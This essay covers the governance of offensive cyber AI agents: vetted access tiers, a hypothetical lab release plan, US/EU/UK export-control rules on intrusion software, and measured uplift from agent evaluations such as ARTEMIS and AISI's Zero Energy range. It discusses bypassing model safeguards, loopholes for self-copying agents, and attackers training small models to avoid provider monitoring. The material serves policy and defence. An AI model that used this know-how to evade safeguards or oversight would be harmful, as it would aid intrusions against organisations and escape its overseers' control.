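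A user's access tier greatly affects how much offensive help they get. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting around a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, so an independent penetration tester who can get only Blue would have received almost none of this help.

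### Who gets left out

O'Shei mainly objects that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects whose code they use have no such budgets. The first list of participants gives this some support. Of the 17 companies named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were banks or investment firms and most of the rest were large technology and security companies. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and the roughly 200 partners it had in June were at most 0.1% of that number.

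The best reply is that a small group can protect many people. If the maker of a widely used program repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who would never have passed the vetting. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners because so many others depend on their code. By June, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

This reply works for shared software but not for the way a particular organisation has set up its own network. A hospital may have weak passwords, a forgotten server or a badly configured firewall, and somebody has to test the hospital's own systems to find them, because checking a software company's code won't reveal them. Offensive agents are meant to make such tests cheap, so restricting access to them deprives small organisations of a protection that patches to shared software cannot replace.

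OpenAI offered $10 million in credits in April, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* later promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. These subsidies lower the price, but an individual maintainer of open-source software still cannot apply for Red. Anthropic's lowest tier does accept individual researchers, and it includes a Mythos model.

Access is also unequal between countries. The June expansion of Glasswing reached India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Samsung and NATO were also included. Most of these are American allies or partners. Anthropic says it intends to expand access much further, and patches for shared software reach users in other countries anyway. But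 a foreign hospital that relies on a hosted American model also depends on the American government, which ordered Anthropic in June to suspend access to two of its models.

Vetting also shortens the head start. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Most security professionals could not apply for a Mythos model until October, which left them two to eight months of that period. OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company announced on 5 November that all Red customers would get the model over the following weeks. But at the end of the month, those customers still needed separate approval.

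Admitting users slowly does less harm when repairs are the bottleneck. Anthropic says defenders can now find flaws faster than they can verify, report and patch them. If so, admitting thousands more users would mainly add to the backlog of the people who maintain shared software. It would still help organisations that want to test and fix their own networks, because they can make the repairs themselves.

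### Leaks and rivals

A vetted user can turn out to be dishonest or careless. The damage is easier to contain with hosted access than when users hold the weights, because someone who steals a login can use the model only until the company notices. The companies have been making logins harder to steal. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September, and it accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer registered. Anthropic's Defense Access users have until 15 December to adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys, which are passwords for programs and work for anyone who copies them.

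These measures do little to stop an approved employee from misusing the model at work. An authorised test and a real attack can use the same commands and differ in whether the target's owner agreed, which the AI company often cannot check. OpenAI admits in its application form that it does not expect to prevent all misuse.

The model's output can also leak. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Each exploit could give someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine. Anyone who obtained the exploits could use them without the model, so OpenAI could not stop their use by closing an account. Vetted access therefore has to cover how users store and share their results as well as who may log in.

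Restricting a model can help even if rivals later release equivalents, because defenders keep the repairs they have already made. So far the leading rivals have mostly imposed similar restrictions. Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards through its Fairwind Program, and OpenAI has its own program, Daybreak. This could change quickly, because one developer could give everyone the capability by publishing comparable weights. Anthropic warned in June that other companies might release such models without safeguards against misuse. Restriction may therefore be useful only for a short time, which gives companies a reason to admit more defenders sooner.

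### A university lab decides what to release

Suppose a university lab has built an abstract simulator of a 40-machine network and trained a policy in it. It then trained a second version in an emulator, where a translation program turns each abstract action into a real command. The lab has logs from 1,000 runs in the emulator and from one supervised test on part of the campus network. A journal has accepted the paper, and the lab has to decide what to release with it.

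It should publish the simulator, because the simulator contains no exploit code and other researchers need it to check the results. Before doing so, it should make sure that the simulated network is not a map of the university's own network and that the translation program is not in the same repository.

Anyone with the simulator can train their own policy. At the top speed of NASimJax, a billion steps of practice take just over four minutes, plus the time the learning algorithm needs. If the lab's simulator is anywhere near as fast, withholding the first trained policy protects almost nobody, and the lab can publish it.

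The second version is different because it can act on real machines when combined with the translation program. The lab should share both only on request, preferably without handing over copies. A researcher could send a description of a test network, and the lab could run the agent on an emulation of it and return the results. If someone has a good reason to need a copy, the lab can check their employer, ask how they will isolate the agent, and have them agree in writing not to pass it on.

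The logs are more dangerous than the first policy, although they look like ordinary records, because any agent that reads text can learn from the real commands in them. The policy works only with the actions it was trained on. Zhuo and colleagues point out that cyber ranges produce detailed records of how exploits unfold, and that developers can easily turn these into training environments. The lab should therefore publish a table with the outcome, length and apparent cause of failure of all 1,000 emulator runs. It can add thirty randomly chosen failed runs, with descriptions in place of the commands, passwords and addresses. Reviewers and other researchers can request the rest on the same terms as the second policy.

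The lab should give the campus logs only to the university's IT department, because they describe weaknesses in a network that people are using.

The lab will have to revisit these decisions. If another team publishes an equally capable agent, there will be little reason to keep the second policy available only on request. If somebody publishes a translation program that fits the simulator's actions, the first policy could become usable against real networks, and the lab will not be able to withdraw it. The lab also has to appoint someone to answer requests after the student who built the agent graduates, or people will soon be unable to get the material it offers on request.

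## The case for export control, and what the rules cover now

Vetted access binds only the companies that choose to offer it. Unless a law forbids it, any other firm can sell an offensive agent to a foreign secret police force. The most developed law of this kind is export control. Governments list sensitive items, and anyone sending one abroad must first check whether the shipment needs a licence and, if so, get one.

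### Why supporters want licences

Governments already control exports of some hacking tools, so they would not have to invent a system for AI agents. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control certain products for breaking into computers. Campaigners had warned that repressive governments were using such products to eavesdrop on dissidents and reporters, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*. The American version of these controls took effect in March 2022, after a long dispute over the wording.

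A licensing rule can also treat buyers differently. A licensing authority can give a Japanese bank access to a hacking tool and deny it to a Chinese ministry, whereas a ban would hurt honest penetration testers. Governments have intelligence about foreign buyers that an AI company cannot get by checking someone's ID.

Export licensing lets officials assess the risk of a sale before it happens. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), requires applicants to list each product with its quantity, price, maker and technical description, according to its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs*. The *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, adds that governments can oversee the international market better if they share and publish their approvals and refusals. Sharing refusals can also make it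 harder for a buyer turned away in one country to buy in another, whereas a customer turned away by OpenAI can try Anthropic.

Export controls on spyware have had mixed results. In 2016 Italy revoked the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export licence. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of its rival FinFisher, which had by then gone out of business, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Yet *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion tools. Licensing has caused serious trouble for some sellers but has not closed the market, and it is hard to know how many countries would have bought such tools without it.

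Spyware is also easier to license than some agents would be. Spyware customers depend on the maker for updates and technical help, as Anderson points out in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a paper for the digital rights organisation Access Now. The maker therefore stays in touch with them and can notice if the software has moved to another country. A company that sells an agent with regular support can do much the same. But people can download an open agentic framework and run it for years without contacting its maker.

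Supporters can also argue that licensing costs honest exporters little. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) estimated that the new American rule would lead to 170 extra licence applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each, they would take 84 hours, worth $2,520. Only about 50 of the applications would be for the new entries on intrusion tools, and BIS expected another 1,010 shipments under those entries to need no application.

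One commenter called the $2,520 a gross underestimate, though no one offered another figure, according to the Federal Register (2022). The commenter was probably right, because the sum covers filling in the form but not the time exporters spend working out whether they need a licence. The estimate also predates the spread of AI agents, which could greatly increase the number of exporters.

### What campaigners and governments asked for

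Campaigners for these controls did not want them to apply to research. In *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, the British group Privacy International supported controls on surveillance systems but said researchers needed to share their work across borders. It argued that export controls should never apply to responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities or to tools for finding them. It promised to ask licensing authorities how they would treat research tools and to "campaign vigorously" against any controls on them.

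Anderson, writing for Access Now, made more detailed requests. Anderson asked authorities not to control exploits or the trade in vulnerabilities, and to publish guidance on which research the rules cover. Authorities reviewing a product should consider its advertising, customers and after-sales support as well as its technical specification, Anderson argued, and should encourage sellers to check who their customers are.

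Both groups were writing about spyware, years before anyone built a capable hacking agent from a language model. Their arguments support requiring a company to get a license before it sells offensive agents to foreign police forces. They give much less support to requiring a license for a university's training environment, which is closer to the research both groups wanted to protect.

Governments have made broader commitments through the Pall Mall Process, which France and Britain launched in 2024 to address commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. The term includes spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers for hire. The two countries brought together 45 states and international organisations in Paris in April 2025, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). The meeting produced *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), which is voluntary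 and non-binding.

States that support the code promise to use these tools only when lawful and necessary, and to consider human rights when applying export controls, CyberScoop reported. They also promise to vet vendors, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins*. Twenty-seven countries have signed, far fewer than the roughly 100 that have bought the tools. SIPRI (2026) drew on the experience of officials and companies in writing its guide to help signatories keep their export-control promises.

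On 13 November 2026 the Pall Mall Process also produced voluntary guidelines for industry. The United States joined Britain and France in backing them, but human rights groups said they fell short (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

### How the American control list works

An American exporter first asks whether the EAR apply to an item. If they do, the exporter looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List that describes the item. Each entry has a code, such as 4D004. The 4 stands for computers, and the letter shows the type of item: A for equipment, D for software and E for technology, which here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item.

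The entry lists the government's reasons for controlling the item, and a chart shows which countries each reason applies to. For intrusion tools, the reasons are national security and anti-terrorism. The national security controls at this level require a licence for every destination except Canada, according to a BIS rule reprinted by vLex. The exporter then checks for a licence exception, which BIS's *License Exceptions* defines as a standing authorisation to export under stated conditions. An item that the EAR cover but no entry describes is labelled EAR99. It can usually be exported without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or to people under sanctions.

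All the entries on hacking tools depend on the term "intrusion software". Under the current definition from BIS, software has to meet two conditions:

1. Its maker specially designed or modified it to escape detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that isolates untrusted code.
2. It extracts data from a device or changes data there, or it diverts a program from its normal course to make it follow instructions from outside.

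The definition excludes debuggers, tools for reverse engineering, software that protects copyright, and software that owners install to track their devices.

The EAR do not list intrusion software itself. They list the products and information that people use to create, deliver and control it:

| Entry | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4A005 | Equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | An appliance that inserts spyware into a target's downloads |
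| 4D004 | Software for the same purposes | The console from which an operator controls spyware |
| 4D001.a | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce items in 4A005 or 4D004 | A program made for building such consoles |
| 4E001.a | Technology to develop, produce or use items in the three entries above | Unpublished designs for a console |
| 4E001.c | Technology to develop intrusion software | Unpublished instructions for making spyware that antivirus programs miss |

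Anderson illustrates the difference with Hacking Team, which sold both the appliance and the console. The controls covered the console that sent commands to the spyware on a victim's phone, but not the spyware itself, because it was intrusion software.

Exploits are outside 4D004 for the same reason, even if they are secret and the flaw is unknown to everyone else. Officials who helped draft the controls told Privacy International that listing malicious code would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from exchanging samples. Separate arms-export rules may apply to military exploits. None of these entries covers a working exploit that a researcher sends to a foreign colleague, but 4E001.c may cover unpublished notes on how to develop it.

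The exclusion could also exempt some AI agents. BIS treats a program that meets the definition of intrusion software as intrusion software even if it also delivers or controls other intrusion software, which puts it outside 4D004. BIS was writing about the code that an attacker places on a victim's machine, but on a literal reading the exclusion could also cover an agent that copies itself to a machine it has broken into and attacks others from there. An agent that stayed on the attacker's computer and sent out exploits could fall under 4D004, although it would be less able to act alone. BIS probably did not intend to control the less autonomous agent and exempt the other.

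The words "specially designed" also narrow the entries. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which someone could use to set off an explosive. The opener is not specially designed for that use because it has no properties that make it particularly suited to it. By the same reasoning, a general coding agent is probably outside 4D004, even if it is good at hacking. Makers can also argue that they developed their software for general purposes, but BIS requires documents from the time of development to support this.

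BIS gives more direct answers about ordinary penetration testing tools. The entries do not cover port scanners, or vulnerability scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them. They do cover tools specially designed to launch exploits that meet the definition of intrusion software. BIS also says that they do not cover a testing tool "not designed to avoid detection" by monitoring tools. But the definition also includes software that defeats protective countermeasures, so a tool that delivers such software could still be a difficult case, even if it is not designed to avoid detection.

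Many commercial testing tools encrypt data or crack passwords. These usually stay under 5D002, an older entry for encryption software with its own licence exception. In 2022 BIS barred sellers from using that exception when they know the tool will be used without authorisation. Otherwise, according to the Federal Register, a seller could have avoided the bar on hacking tools by adding encryption to a tool.

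### Who can receive a tool without a licence

License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) allows most exports under the five entries without a licence. *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the current text in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sorts exports by country and recipient. Groups E:1 and E:2 are embargoed countries, such as Cuba and Iran. Groups D:1 to D:5 contain countries that raise concerns about national security, weapons of mass destruction or missiles, or to which the United States restricts arms sales. China and Russia are in both D:1 and D:5.

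| Recipient's country | Government recipient | Any other recipient |
|---|---|---|
| E:1 or E:2, such as Iran | ACE unavailable | ACE unavailable |
| D:1 or D:5, such as China | ACE unavailable, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus | ACE available only to favoured users, or for vulnerability disclosure and incident response |
| D:2, D:3 or D:4 only, such as Israel | ACE unavailable, with narrow exceptions for Israel and Taiwan | ACE available |
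| Other countries, such as Japan | ACE available | ACE available |

The favoured users are banks and other financial firms, insurers, civil health institutions, and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan let exporters send tools to national incident response teams and send evidence left by an attack to the police.

In these rules, the term "government" covers ministries, state research institutes, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and utilities and transport operators in which a state owns at least a quarter of the voting shares. One commenter complained that companies would have to check each foreign researcher's government ties before discussing a flaw. BIS agreed that this would sometimes be necessary, but kept the rule because the governments in question could otherwise get the tools through intermediaries.

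An American company could send a testing tool without a licence to a state hospital in China, but probably not to a state university. The hospital is a favoured user because the definition of a government recipient excludes health institutions. The university probably counts as part of the government, since BIS includes public higher education among government functions.

An exporter can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect information or computer systems without the owner's permission. This applies to sales to Japan as well as to China. BIS's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a seller deliberately avoids finding out. A seller may be no better than an AI company at telling an honest test from an attack, but it breaks the law if it ignores strong warning signs.

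The EAR also apply inside the United States. If a university laboratory there shows controlled source code to a foreign student, this counts as an export to the student's country. ACE permits it for a Chinese student who does not act for the Chinese government, but not for an Iranian student.

### Disclosing flaws and responding to attacks

Security work would slow down badly if researchers needed a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw. The rules therefore make allowances for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

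The technology entries 4E001.a and 4E001.c do not cover these activities, whoever the recipient is. If an American researcher explains to a Chinese government agency how an attacker could exploit a flaw in the agency's own software, neither entry covers the explanation. The allowance for equipment and software is smaller. ACE lets the researcher send a controlled tool to a private company in China for the same purpose, but sending it to the agency requires a licence.

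The recipient has to be responsible for the repair. BIS says routine sharing for general research does not qualify if the recipient has no such role, although research the participants intend to publish may fall outside the EAR for another reason. Training can qualify when it helps people find and fix weaknesses, but not when the trainer intends to help with offensive operations. Sending an agent to a foreign laboratory so that both teams can study how well it attacks would be hard to describe as disclosure, because neither laboratory is responsible for fixing anything.

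### Why posting code to everyone needs no licence

These controls apply only to items subject to the EAR, and most published software is not. eCFR's *Published* counts unclassified software and technology as published once the public can get them and share them without restriction. Posting them on a public website is enough. The rule also protects some material before publication, such as a manuscript or dataset that a researcher sends to a journal's reviewers.

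When BIS removed publicly available encryption software from the EAR in 2011, it explained that anyone could already download such software, so removing it would not affect export control policy. But published encryption software is excluded only if its source code meets further conditions, which the maker of a framework that encrypts its traffic has to check. Files that a machine can use to produce a gun also remain subject to the EAR after someone posts them online. The United States has therefore made an exception to the exclusion for one kind of dangerous published file, but whether it could do the same for hacking agents is a harder legal question.

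A laboratory can therefore post an offensive agent publicly without a licence, but may need one to send the same code privately to a single foreign partner. This discourages staged release, because an agent shared only with vetted researchers is unpublished and remains fully subject to the EAR. Once the laboratory has posted everything, it can also email the code to that partner without a licence. A laboratory with partners in restricted countries thus has a reason to choose full public release, which is the hardest form to reverse.

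Keeping the agent on an American server avoids much of the problem. According to BIS, running penetration testing software for a foreign client from such a server is not an export. So a laboratory that runs its agent on a partner's test network and returns the results would not be exporting a tool, though unpublished details in the results could count as technology. Hosted AI models raise further questions. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of them.

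### Classifying a simulator, a trained policy and a framework

Suppose an American laboratory wants to share three things. The first is an abstract simulator with no exploit code. The second is a policy trained in that simulator, without any software to turn its choices into real attacks. The third is an agentic framework that the laboratory specially designed to launch exploits that evade antivirus programs. None of them contains encryption, and the laboratory has no reason to expect unauthorised use.

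In the table, "guidance" marks an answer BIS has given in general terms. "Interpretation" marks an answer that applies the wording of the rules to a case BIS's FAQs do not discuss, because the FAQs do not mention AI agents or trained policies.

| Item | Posted publicly | Sold to a private company in Japan | Shared privately with a state university in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulator | No licence (guidance) | Probably no licence (interpretation) | Probably no licence (interpretation) |
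| Trained policy alone | No licence (guidance) | No licence (interpretation) | Unclear, probably no licence (interpretation) |
| Agentic framework | No licence (guidance) | No licence: 4D004 applies (interpretation), but ACE covers the sale (guidance) | Licence needed: 4D004 applies and the university is part of the government (interpretation) |

The simulator neither generates nor delivers intrusion software, so 4D004 does not cover it. The main doubt comes from 4D001.a, which covers software for developing anything in 4D004. If a laboratory built a realistic emulator specifically to train agents that attack real machines, an official could reasonably argue that the emulator was development software. The argument is much weaker for an abstract simulator like this one.

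A trained policy is hard to classify because it may not be software under the EAR. BIS defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas a policy is just numbers. It could instead be technology, if somebody needs the information in it to develop or use a controlled tool. The example includes no such tool, so neither classification clearly leads to a licence requirement. That would change if the laboratory added a translation program that turned the policy's choices into real exploits, because the two together could perform the function 4D004 describes.

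The framework is the clearest case, because BIS says the entries cover testing tools specially designed to launch intrusion software. They probably wouldn't cover a framework that only ran port scanners and summarised their output. If the Chinese partner were a private software company and the laboratory sent the framework to help it fix a particular flaw, ACE would cover the transfer. If the partner were a private company that only wanted to improve its security, the laboratory would need a licence, because BIS rejects that purpose as too general.

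These answers could change if the recipient is on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive most items subject to the EAR, including those labelled EAR99. Several Chinese universities are on it. An official classification from BIS could also change the answers, and it would be sensible for the laboratory to request one for the trained policy.

### European and British rules

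The EU and Britain also follow the Wassenaar list, so their entries for intrusion tools closely resemble the American ones, and both exempt software in the public domain. The main difference is that the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 has no equivalent of ACE, the American exception that favours certain users and treats governments differently from everyone else. A standing EU authorisation covers most listed items exported to a few close partners, including the United States, Britain and Japan. For other destinations, exporters usually need a licence from their national authority. A German company would therefore normally need a licence to send a controlled framework to a private firm in Brazil, while an American company could rely on ACE.

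The EU also requires a licence to export a cyber-surveillance item that is not on its control list if the authorities warn the exporter that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter who discovers such a purpose must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The rule covers items specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data, so it could apply to an agent built to collect a journalist's messages, but probably not to one built to take control of a company's servers.

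Britain left the EU before this regulation took effect. Great Britain kept the EU's older rules, which had no such provision for unlisted surveillance tools, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. According to Anderson, British officials used encryption controls to restrict sales of at least one intrusion product before the newer entries existed. A British exporter who is unsure about a product can ask the government to classify it, and Privacy International reports that officials consider the product's original purpose.

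## How much released agents add to an attacker's ability in tests

Vetting and licensing both burden honest users, and the burden is worthwhile only if the restricted tools would have helped attackers. A decision about release therefore depends on how much a released agent adds to what a person can already do. Researchers have tested offensive agents often enough to know a good deal about what the agents can do alone, but they know much less about this added ability.

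### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can do, or the fall in its cost, that a tool brings. For one kind of attacker, with a fixed target and budget, the increase is

U = p₁ − p₀

where p₀ is the chance of success with existing tools and p₁ is the chance with those tools plus the release. The result depends heavily on who the attacker is and which tools count as existing. Suppose that attackers have these chances of breaking into a certain network (the numbers are invented):

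| Attacker | Free testing tools | Free tools and a plain coding agent | Free tools, the coding agent and a new framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| Professional | 60% | 63% | 65% |

The framework gives novices an uplift of 2 percentage points over the coding agent, which they would have anyway, so 2 points is the relevant figure for deciding whether to publish the framework. The difference between novices in the first and last columns is 18 points, but 16 of those come from the coding agent.

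Success rates also miss savings. If an agent lets a professional do in four hours what used to take forty, U may be zero, but the professional can now attack ten times as many targets. The marginal risk of a release therefore depends on the number of attacks as well as their success rate:

ΔR = (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) × h

Here N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of attacks that criminals attempt each year without and with the release, and h is the average damage from a successful attack. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed in 10% of them, 100 attacks succeed. If a new tool raises the success rate to 12% and makes attempts so cheap that criminals make 2,000 a year, the number of successful attacks rises to 240. A test of success rates would measure only the increase of two percentage points.

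The practice of judging open AI releases by their marginal risk goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (February 2024), in which Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security. The method has six steps. An assessor names the attacker and the kind of attack, describes the risk without the open model, describes the defences that exist without it, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies.

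Kapoor and colleagues also tried the method on automated searches for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk of open models low, partly because they knew of no criminals who had succeeded with one and partly because attackers already had tools for such searches. They said this judgment assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Attackers have since used openly released agents on real targets, so the 2024 judgment needs redoing with the same method. Kapoor and colleagues also said that the method cannot settle a release decision alone, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits.

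### Professionals and agents on a live network

Lin and colleagues built the agent ARTEMIS for the most realistic comparison so far between agents and human professionals. In December 2025 they reported on a test in which ten professionals, each paid $2,000, looked for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS and six existing agents got the same job, and all of them, human and AI, had accounts with a student's permissions. The researchers scored up to ten hours of work, giving points for how hard each flaw was to find and exploit and for how serious it was.

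| Participant | Rank | Valid findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Codex (a coding agent) with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| CyAgent (the *Cybench* agent) with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 4 | 1 |

The other three agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one got stuck early on.

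The version of ARTEMIS that beat nine of the ten professionals cost $59 an hour, close to the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a human tester. The $18-an-hour version, whose price features in the case for publishing, came seventh. Both versions still cost less per valid finding than the professionals did. Each finding cost $66 with the $59 version and $30 with the $18 version, compared with about $87 for the professionals if they all worked the full ten hours at $60 an hour.

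Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 reports were false, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. False reports are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A hospital's IT department has to investigate every report, whereas an intruder can try the supposed flaw and move on when it fails, though the attempt may set off an alarm.

Every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system or administrator access. Attackers with the same skills could therefore break into this network without an agent, and an agent could at most save them time and money. A novice might gain far more, but no novices took part.

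Lin and colleagues also did not test people working together with ARTEMIS, though one result suggests the combination would be stronger. They picked four flaws that the humans had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the cheaper version hints of varying strength. It found all four at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS had trouble noticing promising weaknesses but much less trouble exploiting them, so a knowledgeable person could get better results from it by suggesting where to look. ARTEMIS could also help people, since it exploited one old server that every human who tried had failed to exploit.

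The study was too small for statistical tests, with ten people and one scored run of each agent. The ranking could easily differ on another network.

### Simulated company networks

The models in that comparison are now more than a year old. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested newer ones on its own cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small network with weak defences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI took this as a sign that the gains extended beyond one family of models.

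AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The work took five months, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. A model started with a network connection and no password, and had to take administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December:

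| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate on this network were below 78%. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed on others.

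The conditions also favoured the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the caveats in AISI's technical report. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they could skip part of the intended attack. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. The lack of real users and old equipment could have made the test harder than a real attack, because careless users and old equipment often give intruders an easier way in.

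GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successor always did. Part of this apparent leap may come from small improvements at each step, which compound over a long attack. If an attack needs ten steps in a row and each succeeds with probability q, the whole attack succeeds with probability q¹⁰, which is 3% at q = 0.7 and 60% at q = 0.95. The formula is only a rough guide because agents can retry a failed step or find another route, but it explains why scores on tests of whole attacks can change much faster than scores on tests of single skills.

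GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but other tests show a smaller, though still large, improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, its test of complete attacks, rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. On challenges that use real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level.

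These results are for models that run on OpenAI's servers, normally with safeguards. They show roughly what attackers would gain if they fully bypassed the safeguards, or if somebody published comparable weights. They do not show what a framework or a training environment would add, which are what universities and security companies most often release.

### Model, framework and training

A complete system's score overstates what any one part contributes, so researchers have to change one part at a time to measure its effect. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Kroda Labs) did this for models and frameworks, using 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did it for training, testing a small open-weight model before and after reinforcement learning.

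| What changed | What stayed the same | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | Plain coding agent | 104 web applications | 67.3% | 92.3% |
| Framework, from the plain agent to MAPTA | GPT-5 | 104 web applications | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Framework, from the plain agent to PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 104 web applications | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| Training, from none to two stages | Small open-weight model | AutoPenBench, 33 tasks | 3.0% | 24.2% |
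| Training, from none to two stages | Small open-weight model | *Cybench*, 40 tasks | 7.5% | 15.0% |

On the web applications, the better model added 25 percentage points, and the two frameworks added 9.6 and 5.2. Kroda Labs also gave the newer models more money to spend on each task, but this explains little of the difference, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks (86%) within GPT-5's limit of 75 cents. The framework figures are less certain because Kroda Labs took them from other researchers' papers.

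An attacker without a framework can also try again. Kroda Labs ran the plain agent with GPT-5 twice, and it solved 77.9% of the tasks in at least one of the two runs, slightly more than MAPTA solved in one. The two runs cost about $55 and MAPTA's single run cost $21, so on this test the framework's only benefit to an attacker was saving about $34.

Frameworks seem to matter more on long tasks. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks in *Cybench* and the older CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. ARTEMIS plans the work, keeps notes and passes tasks to helper agents, but according to Lin and colleagues it gives the model no new knowledge of security. These functions are of little use on a short puzzle, so a developer who tests a framework only on short puzzles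 could badly underestimate what it adds to an intrusion.

Kong and colleagues studied a model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. They trained it on more than 500 expert solutions to practice hacking exercises, then had it learn by trial and error in a public capture-the-flag environment. The percentages in the table are based on few tasks. With three attempts at each task, the model solved one of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks before training and eight after. With either stage of training alone, it solved three. On Cybench, it went from three tasks to six.

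This is some evidence that a public training environment can add to the ability of a public model. The environment was an existing benchmark, so the result also supports the worry that benchmark tasks can become training material. The trained model did slightly better on AutoPenBench than GPT-4o, a much larger hosted model, but larger models soon surpassed that level. It scored 15% on *Cybench*, while a hosted model had reached 55% by December 2025, though the two tests had different limits. An attacker would have had little reason to train the small model unless they lacked access to the larger one or wanted to keep an AI company from seeing their requests.

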